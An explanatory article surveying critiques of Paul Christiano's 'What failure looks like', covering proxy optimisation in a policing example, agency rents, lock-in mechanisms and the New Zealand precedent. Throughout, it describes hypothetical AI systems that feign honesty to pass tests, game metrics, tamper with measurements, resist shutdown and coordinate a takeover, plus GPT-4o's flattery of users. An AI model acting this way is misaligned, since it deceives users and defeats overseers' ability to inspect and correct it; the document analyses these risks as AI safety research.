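# Critiques and reinterpretations of Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like," 2019 to 2021

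## Christiano's two stories of AI failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a short essay about how humanity could lose control of its future to AI without any single system seizing power overnight. Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted it on 17 March 2019 to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. It tells two stories. In the Part I story, AI becomes very good at hitting targets that people can measure, and what people actually want gradually stops shaping society. In the Part II story, training produces AI systems that seek influence, behave well while that serves their aims, and stop when humans can no longer recover. Over the next two years, critics and defenders argued about nearly every step of both stories.

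### The rejected picture and the assumptions

Christiano wanted to describe AI failure in a world closer to the present one, with many AI systems doing ordinary work for companies and governments. He thought things would probably not go wrong in the familiar way, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and soon gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He did not present the underlying worries as new.

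Both stories assume that nobody has solved intent alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned in this sense when it is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the boss liked apples. The stories describe the opposite case, in which competent systems work towards something other than what their operators want.

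Both stories also assume that society has put AI to work widely, which requires that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is not too fast. Christiano usually counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If takeoff is much faster than that, he expects something closer to the familiar disaster, because the same problems would play out inside one AI lab. He wrote that he would be scared even if a slow takeoff gave people several years to adapt.

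In the comments under the essay, Christiano said that in his median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The two stories describe cases where they don't, so neither is a forecast of what will probably happen.

### Part I: getting what you measure

Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would move his vote. Success comes quickly and is easy to see. But no quick test shows whether Alice's victory would bring the society Bob wants, so trial and error alone cannot help him decide, and somebody has to understand why the help would lead to a good result. Christiano gives several similar pairs, such as reported life satisfaction and a good life, or wealth on paper and real control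 over resources.

The measurable half of each pair is a proxy for a goal that is hard to measure. Institutions relied on proxies long before AI, with familiar distortions. Christiano claims that machine learning widens the gap between proxy and goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Tobias Baumann asked in a comment why this should hold for advanced AI, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with methods that amount to "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". The Part I story therefore relies on a guess about how developers will go on building AI.

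Policing is one of Christiano's examples. He describes only the start and end of the case, and readers have to infer the middle from his general argument.

Residents want to be safe. A police department can count complaints, reported crimes and survey answers about how safe people feel, so it uses AI to improve those numbers. At first, good police work may be the easiest way to do that, so the numbers and actual safety improve together. Other institutions do the same with their own proxies. Companies pursue profit as a measure of value to customers, and legislators pursue the appearance of solving problems.

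Once real improvements run out, the system can still raise its scores by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing residents. The proxy then diverges from the goal, because people report feeling safer without being safer.

At first, officials notice and repair the damage. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined an AI told to cut the crime rate that makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people fill it in. Hobson argued that humans would quickly see this and patch the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and therefore expected any mismatch of goals to stay fairly minor. Christiano accepts that repairs work for a while, as people improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. But he expects the system to grow so complex that human reasoning can no longer work out which repairs are good. Choosing repairs then requires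 its own trial and error, with its own measurable target. In the policing case, the department would be using AI to check its AI, and judging the checkers by yet another set of figures. Eventually, he writes, attempts at large-scale reform run into the combined opposition of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

In Christiano's first story, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but the published figures are good and people really do get richer for a time. Populist movements push for reform without a clear target. A country that restrains AI falls behind economically and militarily. By then, human reasoning has lost its influence because it cannot compete with manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error.

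The Part I story depends heavily on human reasoning falling behind. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who found the essay compelling overall, doubted that it would, because people with powerful AI would naturally use it to improve their own thinking. He somewhat expected the Part I problem to be solved by default. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the story simply described current events, since society already struggled to value anything outside a short feedback loop. If Mowshowitz is right, the mechanism is real, but its existence today does not show how much worse AI would make it.

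### Part II: influence-seeking systems

Part II of *What failure looks like* adds systems with aims of their own. It begins with patterns that tend to expand their influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. These patterns come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort restrains them. A Vox article took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano told commenters that he meant something much broader, with control of the military as a central example.

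Training could produce influence-seeking without anyone intending it. Training searches through an enormous number of policies, the rules by which a system turns what it observes into what it does, and refines the ones that score well. One of these policies might understand the world in detail and aim at influence. Developers deploy systems that score well, and deployment brings influence, so this policy would try to score as well as it could. Its score would look the same as that of a policy that aims only to do the job. In a 2023 reply to a reader, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It can reason that performing well in training will get it paperclips later, so it performs well and training selects it.

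Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He feared it could be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He was partly reassured that training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might reach policies that do roughly the right thing early, while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn a good score. But training would eventually reach systems sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to score well, and if such a system still understood its goal imperfectly, a slight push towards influence would improve its score as well as a slightly better understanding would. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers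 worked hard to prevent it.

Selecting for good behaviour does not clearly help. If the police department tests several AI systems and gives more authority to the ones that seem honest and obedient, it rewards systems that have worked out that seeming honest brings authority as much as it rewards honest ones. A careless test makes this worse, because an influence-seeker will put more effort into gaming it than an honest system will. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and they work only while the suppressor can out-think the influence-seeker. Once AI systems out-think human inspectors, the inspectors must also be AI systems, and training them carries the same risk of producing influence-seekers.

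Some failures would be early and visible. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or a police system might start seizing resources and defending itself against shutdown once people detect its misbehaviour. People would understand the general danger, but precautions are expensive, and a society that is good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one that would prompt it to pay for them.

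The turning point comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeker does best by being useful. Afterwards, it may gain more from a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or a similar shock. A few systems go wrong, which pushes others into conditions unlike those they were trained in, and those fail too, while frightened people make the disorder worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they would share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not remove. The failure could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and then find that their response to the disobedience fails in the same way.

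Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, saw in this the "treacherous turn" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Christiano's version involves many systems, which raises the question of whether they would turn at the same time. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes often on AI risk, answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at around the same time without strong coordination. The example shows that mass defection doesn't require a binding pact, but Ngo said that whether AI systems would find such a moment attractive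 depended on messy details such as the balance between attack and defence.

### What the essay left unspecified

Shah called the essay "light on concrete details". Ngo went back to it for examples of influence-seeking agents, found it "all very vague", and lowered his confidence in the scenario. Much of the later dispute concerns four questions that *What failure looks like* leaves open.

Christiano does not make clear how capable and goal-directed the Part I systems are. His phrase "powerful optimization" could mean narrow tools that people operate or agents that plan ahead. The difference matters in the policing case because a police chief can switch off a tool that inflates the statistics, whereas an agent might anticipate the shutdown and prevent it.

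Christiano also does not fully explain why the damage would be permanent. In the Part I story, reformers meet growing opposition, but he does not show that a society that finally understood its situation could never undo the damage. For Part II, Ngo asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from defeating them one at a time.

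The end state is also unclear. Part I ends with humanity spreading through the stars while current human values are one weak force among many. A reader could take that as a prosperous world that humans no longer run, or as something far worse. Christiano soon conceded that he had miscommunicated how the stories end.

The two stories overlap. Christiano says that entrenched influence-seekers could quickly turn the Part I world into a much worse one, and that there is no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that is not pursuing the proxy at all. This leaves open whether Part I is a catastrophe in its own right or mainly the setting for Part II.

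### Wei Dai's objection and the later responses

Dai's main complaint was about what the essay left out. AI risk is "disjunctive", Dai wrote, meaning that there are many separate routes to disaster and no one story is likely to cover most of them. Dai listed five others:

- AI-powered propaganda drives people effectively insane.
- Groups of humans settle the universe with AI help and build utopias that are in fact terrible.
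- AI-run companies merge until one AI controls a country's whole economy, and that AI later turns on humanity.
- AI systems fix human values in place too early, in a mistaken form.
- The familiar sudden takeover happens after all.

Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He counted the merging companies and the sudden takeover as factors that would compound the failures he described, and the other three as different problems. Dai questioned this division because mass propaganda seemed to Dai like an extreme case of AI pursuing what it can measure. Dai also admitted missing the sentence that limited the essay's scope, partly because of a formatting bug, but still worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only danger. Christiano is right about what he claimed, because the sentence is there, but it does little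 to address Dai's worry about what readers remember, since one careful reader overlooked it.

The main responses after that came in this order:

- **Spring 2019:** the economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents who work for others.
- **22 May 2019:** Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered that Hanson was assuming institutions or rivals strong enough to stop AI agents from abusing their power.
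- **27 December 2019:** the forum user Grue_Slinky asked what the history of earlier technology could show about the two stories.
- **July 2020:** in an interview on the Future of Humanity Institute's page *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel called for much closer analysis of the case for AI risk.
- **20 September 2020:** Sam Clarke, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, looked for mechanisms that could make the Part I story permanent.
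- **January 2021:** Ngo questioned how much danger narrow AI without goals of its own could pose.
- **March 2021:** Andrew Critch retold the failure as a product of competition among many AI systems and the institutions that use them.

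## Would AI systems gain influence at human expense?

Both of Christiano's stories depend on influence passing from people to AI systems. In the Part I story, this begins when machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. In a December 2019 post, Grue_Slinky challenged that first step with a story about a diet.

### Evidence from older and newer technology

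In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his meals. After collecting data on foods, he told his wife to feed him the diet calculated on an IBM 701 computer, starting that night. The solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

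Grue_Slinky thought people usually try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 could have worried that the computer age would make people forget love, honour and justice, which no machine could calculate, but that didn't happen.

One commenter replied that Part I describes a world in which AI runs perhaps 90 per cent of the economy, which has no real historical precedent. Another pointed out that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore. A system that learns by acting has to act before anyone can see what it has learned, and its mistakes are subtler. The analogy is weakest on this last point, because the vinegar was obviously absurd, while the police department in Christiano's example sees figures that look like success.

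Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of Part I by the end of 2019, although companies had already deployed plenty of machine learning. Commenters suggested two possible examples. One was bias in automated decisions, since nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. The other was computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a social media system that maximises clicks learns to make its users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Christiano later declined to count Facebook's news feed as AI steering the future in any meaningful sense, comparing it to a toaster steering the world towards more toast.

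A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in standard evaluations and trial users liked it.

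OpenAI therefore followed the proxy over human judgement, though it had both, which is the fault Christiano describes. The correction fits Grue_Slinky's picture better, since users complained and OpenAI began restoring the older version within days. It could do so because the flattery was obvious and the old model was still available, so we can infer little from the case about faults that users enjoy and never notice.

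Grue_Slinky also objected that measurability is only one of many things that make a problem easy or hard for machine learning. A country's GDP is easy to measure, for example, but a few hundred data points are too few to train on. AI might therefore advance microeconomics faster than macroeconomics, and one could write a disaster story about that gap too. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits, and that getting AI to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to remain a problem.

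In a comment on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann had objected more broadly that people and companies already chase what they can measure and seek influence, and that societies usually keep both in check to some degree. He saw these as perennial problems that advanced AI might make better or worse. Christiano's answer about trial and error gives a reason to expect AI to make them worse, but only while developers rely on trial and error.

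### What kind of AI the first story needs

Ngo doubted that AI without general intelligence or goals of its own could do what Part I requires. In January 2021, in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he asked how anyone would train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later, or how a police system would stop surveys from exposing police failures. He argued that to optimize a proxy that far while people resisted, a system would have to reason about many things that nobody measures. But a system that general could probably learn vague goals from instructions, as people do. If it resisted correction instead, Ngo thought, that would be the familiar problem of misaligned agents, not a separate danger.

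Christiano replied that he had never meant the Part I systems to be narrow. They understand the world in detail, while their developers work by trial and error. Because developers don't understand what a system is doing, they can only choose it by results they can measure. Ngo accepted the correction, added a note that he no longer fully endorsed his criticism, and removed the criticism from the version on the Effective Altruism Forum.

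The two then argued about what a capable system would aim for on a task that takes years if it had been trained on short tasks with quick feedback. Ngo said that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short task is unlikely to instil the long-term aim. He expected developers to train systems to follow instructions across many tasks, which would not strongly bias them towards measurable goals. Christiano thought the same training could just as naturally teach a system to do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly. Such a system would serve the chief of police well until impressing the chief became easier than reducing crime.

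Ngo also distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the slower checks made after deployment. For example, a police department might train its system on monthly complaints and commission an independent survey of victims two years later. Ngo argued that a system never trained on the survey would not have learned to game it. Christiano expected developers to close much of this gap, because they want systems that pass the later checks too. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. It would be harder to train systems on what people really want, because people can barely define it.

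Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed to know how training would generalise. Christiano thought there was close to a 50 per cent chance that feedback over usefully long periods would be too expensive for training. Ngo ended up much more sympathetic to the argument than he had been when he wrote the post.

A system can pursue a proxy without taking influence from anyone. Christiano connected the two by arguing that organisations with measurable goals pursue them more effectively, and so control a growing share of resources. Ngo objected that this holds only where success depends on people who look at metrics. For example, a firm that maximises revenue growth may go bankrupt while a more careful rival survives. Christiano replied that survival and long-run profit are also measurable.

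Ngo added that someone could have written a similar warning centuries ago about machines replacing human muscle. Christiano thought the two cases differed because physical power serves any long-term goal about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some much better than others. If he is right, people could benefit enormously from AI and still lose influence, because systems pursuing other goals would benefit more.

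### Agency rents and the human share

Economists have long studied how much an agent can take from a principal, the person who pays it for help. The agent earns an agency rent, a gain beyond the ordinary price of the work, when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does. For example, a homeowner who cannot tell how long a repair should take may pay for four days of work on a two-day job.

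Robin Hanson read Christiano's essay as a prediction about such rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he listed what makes the relationship harder:

- Agents can hide relevant information and actions.
- Results are noisy, or depend only loosely on effort.
- The parties are impatient and averse to risk.
- Agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate.
- Principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.

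Intelligence is not on the list. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they typically find modest rents. Hanson's default guess was that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much. He thought Christiano's argument required losses to grow so steeply that better agents would leave humanity ruined. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspected the opposite.

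Stuart Armstrong replied with real cases of child monarchs deposed by officials who served them. Richard III, the official protector of young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Economists mostly study settings in which courts enforce contracts and punish gross abuse, and Armstrong did not think institutions could reliably do the same with powerful AI. He added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that such cases would suggest a wider gap in ability makes betrayal likelier only if child rulers fall more often than adults. Armstrong's examples show how much Hanson's argument depends on enforcement, though they cannot establish whether child rulers fall more often.

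In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the research itself. They agreed with Armstrong that most models assume enforceable contracts, but expected people to stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. One reader doubted this, because people might tolerate small losses in exchange for large benefits. A bigger problem for Hanson's argument was that economists had rarely studied principals less capable than their agents. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and talked to specialists but found only two such papers, so the absence of evidence that smarter agents are worse carries little weight.

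Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents, and he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and humans would then share the world with a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He was concerned because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as about wealth. The worst losses would come later, when AI systems used what they had accumulated. Carlier and Davidson noted that if an agent spends its wages on a gun and shoots its employer, the harm is terrible, but no economist would count it as an agency rent.

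Human wealth can rise while the human share of total wealth falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that people start with 100 units of wealth and AI systems with none. Human wealth doubles every decade, and AI systems keep a rent equal to 10 per cent of each decade's human gain. They reinvest everything, so their existing wealth quadruples every decade.

| Decades passed | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
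|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 87% |
| 3 | 800 | 280 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 4,960 | 39% |

People end up 32 times richer but hold a minority of the wealth, even though the rent never exceeds 10 per cent. Most of the shift happens because AI wealth grows faster than human wealth. If AI wealth only doubled each decade, as human wealth does, people would still hold 80 per cent after five decades. Modest rents support Christiano's argument only if AI systems can keep them and invest them well.

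That condition may not be met. Hanson noted that most of the wealth AI generates could go to its owners, and Carlier and Davidson pointed out that a system its operators switch off after each job may have no way to save. The size of the rents is also uncertain. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and opaque, but competition among easily copied AI systems should lower them. Wei Dai asked why competition would not eliminate rents. Carlier and Davidson thought that would take nearly perfect competition, but they withdrew their claim that agents would inevitably extract some rent.

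By September 2019, Christiano had told Hanson that the essay was not about an agency problem. Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that this left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought that was its whole point. He now understood Christiano to be worried about the redistribution of wealth. Hanson said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI would do so more severely or more suddenly, or why it called for early action.

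He also objected to Carlier and Davidson's account of his position. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different must argue for it, not that the economic research was strong evidence against high rents. He dismissed their complaint that the models were limited and sensitive to assumptions, saying that critics could make it about any theory. That defends economics in general, but studies of weak principals are still missing. His challenge on the redistribution of wealth is stronger, because Christiano's short statement does not estimate how fast AI systems would accumulate wealth.

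### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, aimed most of his criticism at an older argument. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) made the case for "measured skepticism" before Christiano published his essay. In an interview the institute posted in July 2020, Garfinkel mainly criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and related writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a sudden takeover by a single system with a badly chosen goal, a scenario Christiano set aside.

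Garfinkel did not expect capabilities to race ahead while developers separately tried to work out what goals to install. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question thread that accompanied the interview, he gave the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal was to minimise dust. He thought its makers would notice the mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could turn a door knob. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, at 0.1 to 1 per cent over the next century, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work.

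Garfinkel said less about Christiano's essay and was less critical of it. He had found that safety researchers often agreed with his criticisms because they had already moved towards arguments like Christiano's, which he wanted someone to develop more fully. When a reader asked whether Hanson's critique still deserved attention, Garfinkel said there was more thinking to do but that he was "pretty persuaded" by Carlier and Davidson's conclusion. They had concluded that existing economic models provide little evidence either way, so his agreement weakens Hanson's objection without endorsing Christiano's story.

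Garfinkel had one direct objection to Part I, which Carlier and Davidson recorded. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, people have used more and more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This counts against a version of Part I in which living standards collapse. It has less force against the version Christiano gave Carlier and Davidson, in which people grow richer but still lose influence.

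In later short posts under the name bgarfinkel, he questioned how much control over the future humanity has to lose, since nobody chose the spread of farming or the states, slavery and disease that came with it. He suggested a more precise worry, that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. He thought this could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended.

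### Whether influence-seekers would act together

The Part II story also depends on AI systems turning their influence against people at about the same time. Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose. Dai replied with the example of China's warlords, and also explained why AI systems might want a catastrophe.

AI systems might expect humans to unite and take back the influence they had lost unless something stopped them. The systems might also see a chance to seize human property during the disorder, or expect frightened people to hand them more power in the hope of restoring order. Dai suggested that world leaders don't all launch coups today because most of them, especially in rich democracies, could do nothing afterwards that would serve their values better than the power they already have.

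Ngo thought the answer depended on how power was divided among the systems. A group of systems that wanted a catastrophe would struggle to cause one against the opposition of the rest if each system had about as much power as a company does now, but would find it fairly easy if each had the power of a country. He also wanted to know how many powerful systems would be mostly aligned, how willing the others would be to take risks, and what rules they would set up among themselves. Another reader thought such a group would face a further difficulty because each member would be tempted to move first, and an early attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

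Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually become strong enough if nobody solved alignment. Ngo said they probably would, though he was very unsure. Dai also suggested that AI systems might instead leave people alone because they expected to gain control of most of the universe anyway.

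## Would the first story be permanent, and how bad would it be?

Even if AI systems did gain influence at human expense, people might later take it back. Clarke started from this possibility in September 2020, after about 70 hours of work and conversations with around ten people. Nothing in the Part I story directly kills everyone, so it is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if humanity gets stuck with a much worse future than it could have had (known as lock-in). Clarke acknowledged that the story might instead make other disasters more likely, but set that possibility aside.

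### Five ways to get stuck

Clarke describes five mechanisms, beginning with short-term incentives. A police chief might realise that the department's software lowers reported crime without making anyone safer. If the chief dropped it, the figures would go back up, departments that kept it would look better, and the chief might lose the job. This is a collective action problem, because the departments might all be better off if they stopped together, but none gains by stopping alone. Clarke's real example is predictive policing in the United States, where departments kept using algorithms biased against people of colour because that was cheaper than hiring staff to think about fairness.

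The next mechanism is regulatory capture. People who profit from these systems will pay to protect them. Facebook, for example, spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to bring in new rules.

The situation Christiano's essay describes is also ambiguous, because the figures are good but people feel vaguely uneasy. Clarke adds that people will struggle to act together on a problem while they disagree about whether it exists.

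Clarke introduces dependency by asking what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society and make conflict more likely. AI adds the problem of deskilling. If AI systems did the work of most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and eventually few people could take the work back.

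The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. Their manipulation in Christiano's story could go so far that hardly anyone notices a problem. The systems might also resist shutdown, because switching off a system that keeps the public's reported sense of security high would lower it.

How far the AI systems could go depends on how general they are. A police system that only has to minimise complaints by the end of the day won't run a campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, though it might offer better protection to residents who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research on better AI or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that anyone seeking economic, political or military gain would want the more general kind because long-term planning is so useful.

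Clarke thinks competition, lobbying and ambiguity can delay a correction but not rule it out, because they make people less willing to act, not less able. Clarke names dependency, deskilling and opposition as the mechanisms that could make the loss permanent, because the first two take away the ability to run society without AI and opposition adds an adversary. But Clarke is less sure about dependency than the post's summary suggests. Just before turning to opposition, Clarke asks whether people wouldn't eventually notice the problem and fix it, even if that meant some reskilling and instability. Only opposition explains why they might not, so the argument for permanence depends mostly on it.

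### New Zealand and other precedents

The closest historical parallel Clarke gives is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But every sale gave the British more room for settlers and more control over an economy based on farming. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

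The danger was hard to see at first. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made the Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land under an 1863 law, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Clarke writes that Māori values have since been only one influence among many, which closely matches the end of Christiano's Part I.

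Two other precedents fit less closely. Competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change until some of the damage was irreversible, but that damage is permanent because of physics. Farming communities displaced foragers by outnumbering them, and then could not return to foraging because they had too many people to feed and had lost the old skills. Researchers still dispute some of the evidence that farming made life worse.

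The New Zealand case is also an imperfect analogy, because the British arrived with aims of their own and an empire behind them, whereas the people who stand to lose influence to AI are also building and testing it. The case shows how trade that benefits both sides can end in lasting loss once one side is strong enough to take the rest, but it can't show that systems trained on proxies would behave like settlers. Clarke also picked cases in which the mechanisms had done harm and left the search for cases in which they hadn't to future work, so we can't tell how often societies escape that harm.

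Clarke thought the mechanisms would probably be stronger with AI. Misinformation could split people's attention enough to prevent joint action, even if it convinced nobody. Farming and industry still needed human workers at most stages, whereas an economy run by AI might not. Faster harm could be harder to ignore but leave less time to respond.

Rohin Shah broadly agreed and called New Zealand "a surprisingly good fit". He thought dependency and opposition were the most important of the five reasons to expect lock-in. But he questioned the predictive policing example, because he wasn't sure that people, even after careful thought, would choose more crime with only human bias over less crime with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted this, but added that using the algorithm now might entrench it or set a precedent for more dangerous systems later.

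Shah and Clarke also disagreed about how easily people could catch an AI system tampering with its own measurements. Clarke compared such tampering to the manipulation of CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40 per cent. People eventually caught the manipulation, but Clarke feared the same thing would be harder to catch in a machine learning system.

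Shah replied that such systems are easier to interpret than people are. He expected them to replace individual workers, not whole institutions, while people could still prevent the failure. A commenter, Ofer, pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but you can't ask Facebook's algorithm why it showed someone a post. Clarke agreed that Part I was closer to AI replacing individuals, but thought competition might favour organisations of AI systems that look nothing like human ones. Shah accepted that too, and said his own argument was "not a particularly strong" one.

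### Whether lock-in requires power-seeking

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI risk, had argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that a world partly guided by human values would be unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would eventually lose nearly all control. The only lasting middle case he could imagine was a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems took over the United States and China while those in Japan stayed under human control.

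Another commenter, SoerenMind, agreed that the world would end up at one extreme or the other, but doubted that people could so easily reach the good one. Somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan works only if people can check the solutions. If they can't, they will have to judge the AI's alignment research by how convincing it looks, and the problem in Part I will affect that research too. Shulman's argument gives a good reason to think the intermediate period would be short, but it doesn't establish which extreme would follow.

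The forum user Mauricio ("Mau") later went through Clarke's list of mechanisms looking for one that could plausibly turn misaligned AI into an existential catastrophe without the AI seeking power, and found none. Collective action problems and ambiguity are serious today, but Mauricio saw no reason for them to get much worse over hundreds of years unless something actively worsened them. Mauricio also argued that the worry about regulatory capture concerns the people who control AI, so aligning AI with their wishes wouldn't help, and that opposition from AI systems is already a form of power-seeking.

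On the remaining worry, dependency, Mauricio argued that relying on AI does no lasting harm if people can still find its faults and fix them. On this view, the right comparison is with improving social media rather than banning it, and YouTube had already changed its recommendation system from one that maximised clicks to one that learned from human feedback. This is a good answer to the electricity example, since people who can't give up electricity can still rewire the grid. The YouTube case is less reassuring. It shows that a company can change a system it depends on, but not that the change will bring the system closer to what people want, because human feedback is also a proxy, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

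Christiano largely agreed with Mauricio. In a clarification that Mauricio later quoted under *What failure looks like*, Christiano described catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, and he considered power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". He thought that even without power-seeking, relying on measurable goals might keep AI from helping with hard problems such as improving governance. He compared that to the failures of the education system and did not count it as an existential risk.

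In later comments Clarke, who had made the same mistake as Ngo about the Part I systems, described both stories as AI takeovers by equally capable and goal-directed systems. On this reading, the stories differ in the goals the systems learn. In Part II, a system learns a goal unrelated to its training objective, such as avoiding shutdown. In Part I, the police department's system learns to keep the safety figures high, and it resists reform because reform would lower them.

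Part I therefore gives little reason to fear a permanent loss of control if one doubts that AI systems will seek power. Something else would have to make the loss permanent, and Critch later proposed competition itself.

In a December 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take work back from AI. They might have nobody else who could do it nearly as well. And by the time they realised things were going badly, 10 billion humans might be outnumbered by 100 billion AI systems of human ability, which could stop them. He didn't expect people to resist much. By default, he pictured a very rich person who keeps giving instructions and never finds out why nothing happens. If people did resist strongly, he thought it could lead to violent conflict.

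### How bad the outcome would be

Vox's article on Christiano's essay summarised the first story as one of "human irrelevance", in which people become agents of the machines they created. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers to this conclusion and hid the fact that AI systems would end up controlling military force and using it to take what humans owned.

Christiano conceded the point about the ending but defended part of the scenario. He thought developers in Part I could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had warned that such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most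 ways of doing this involve suspicious steps that a weaker AI could spot, so this protection would fail only quite late.

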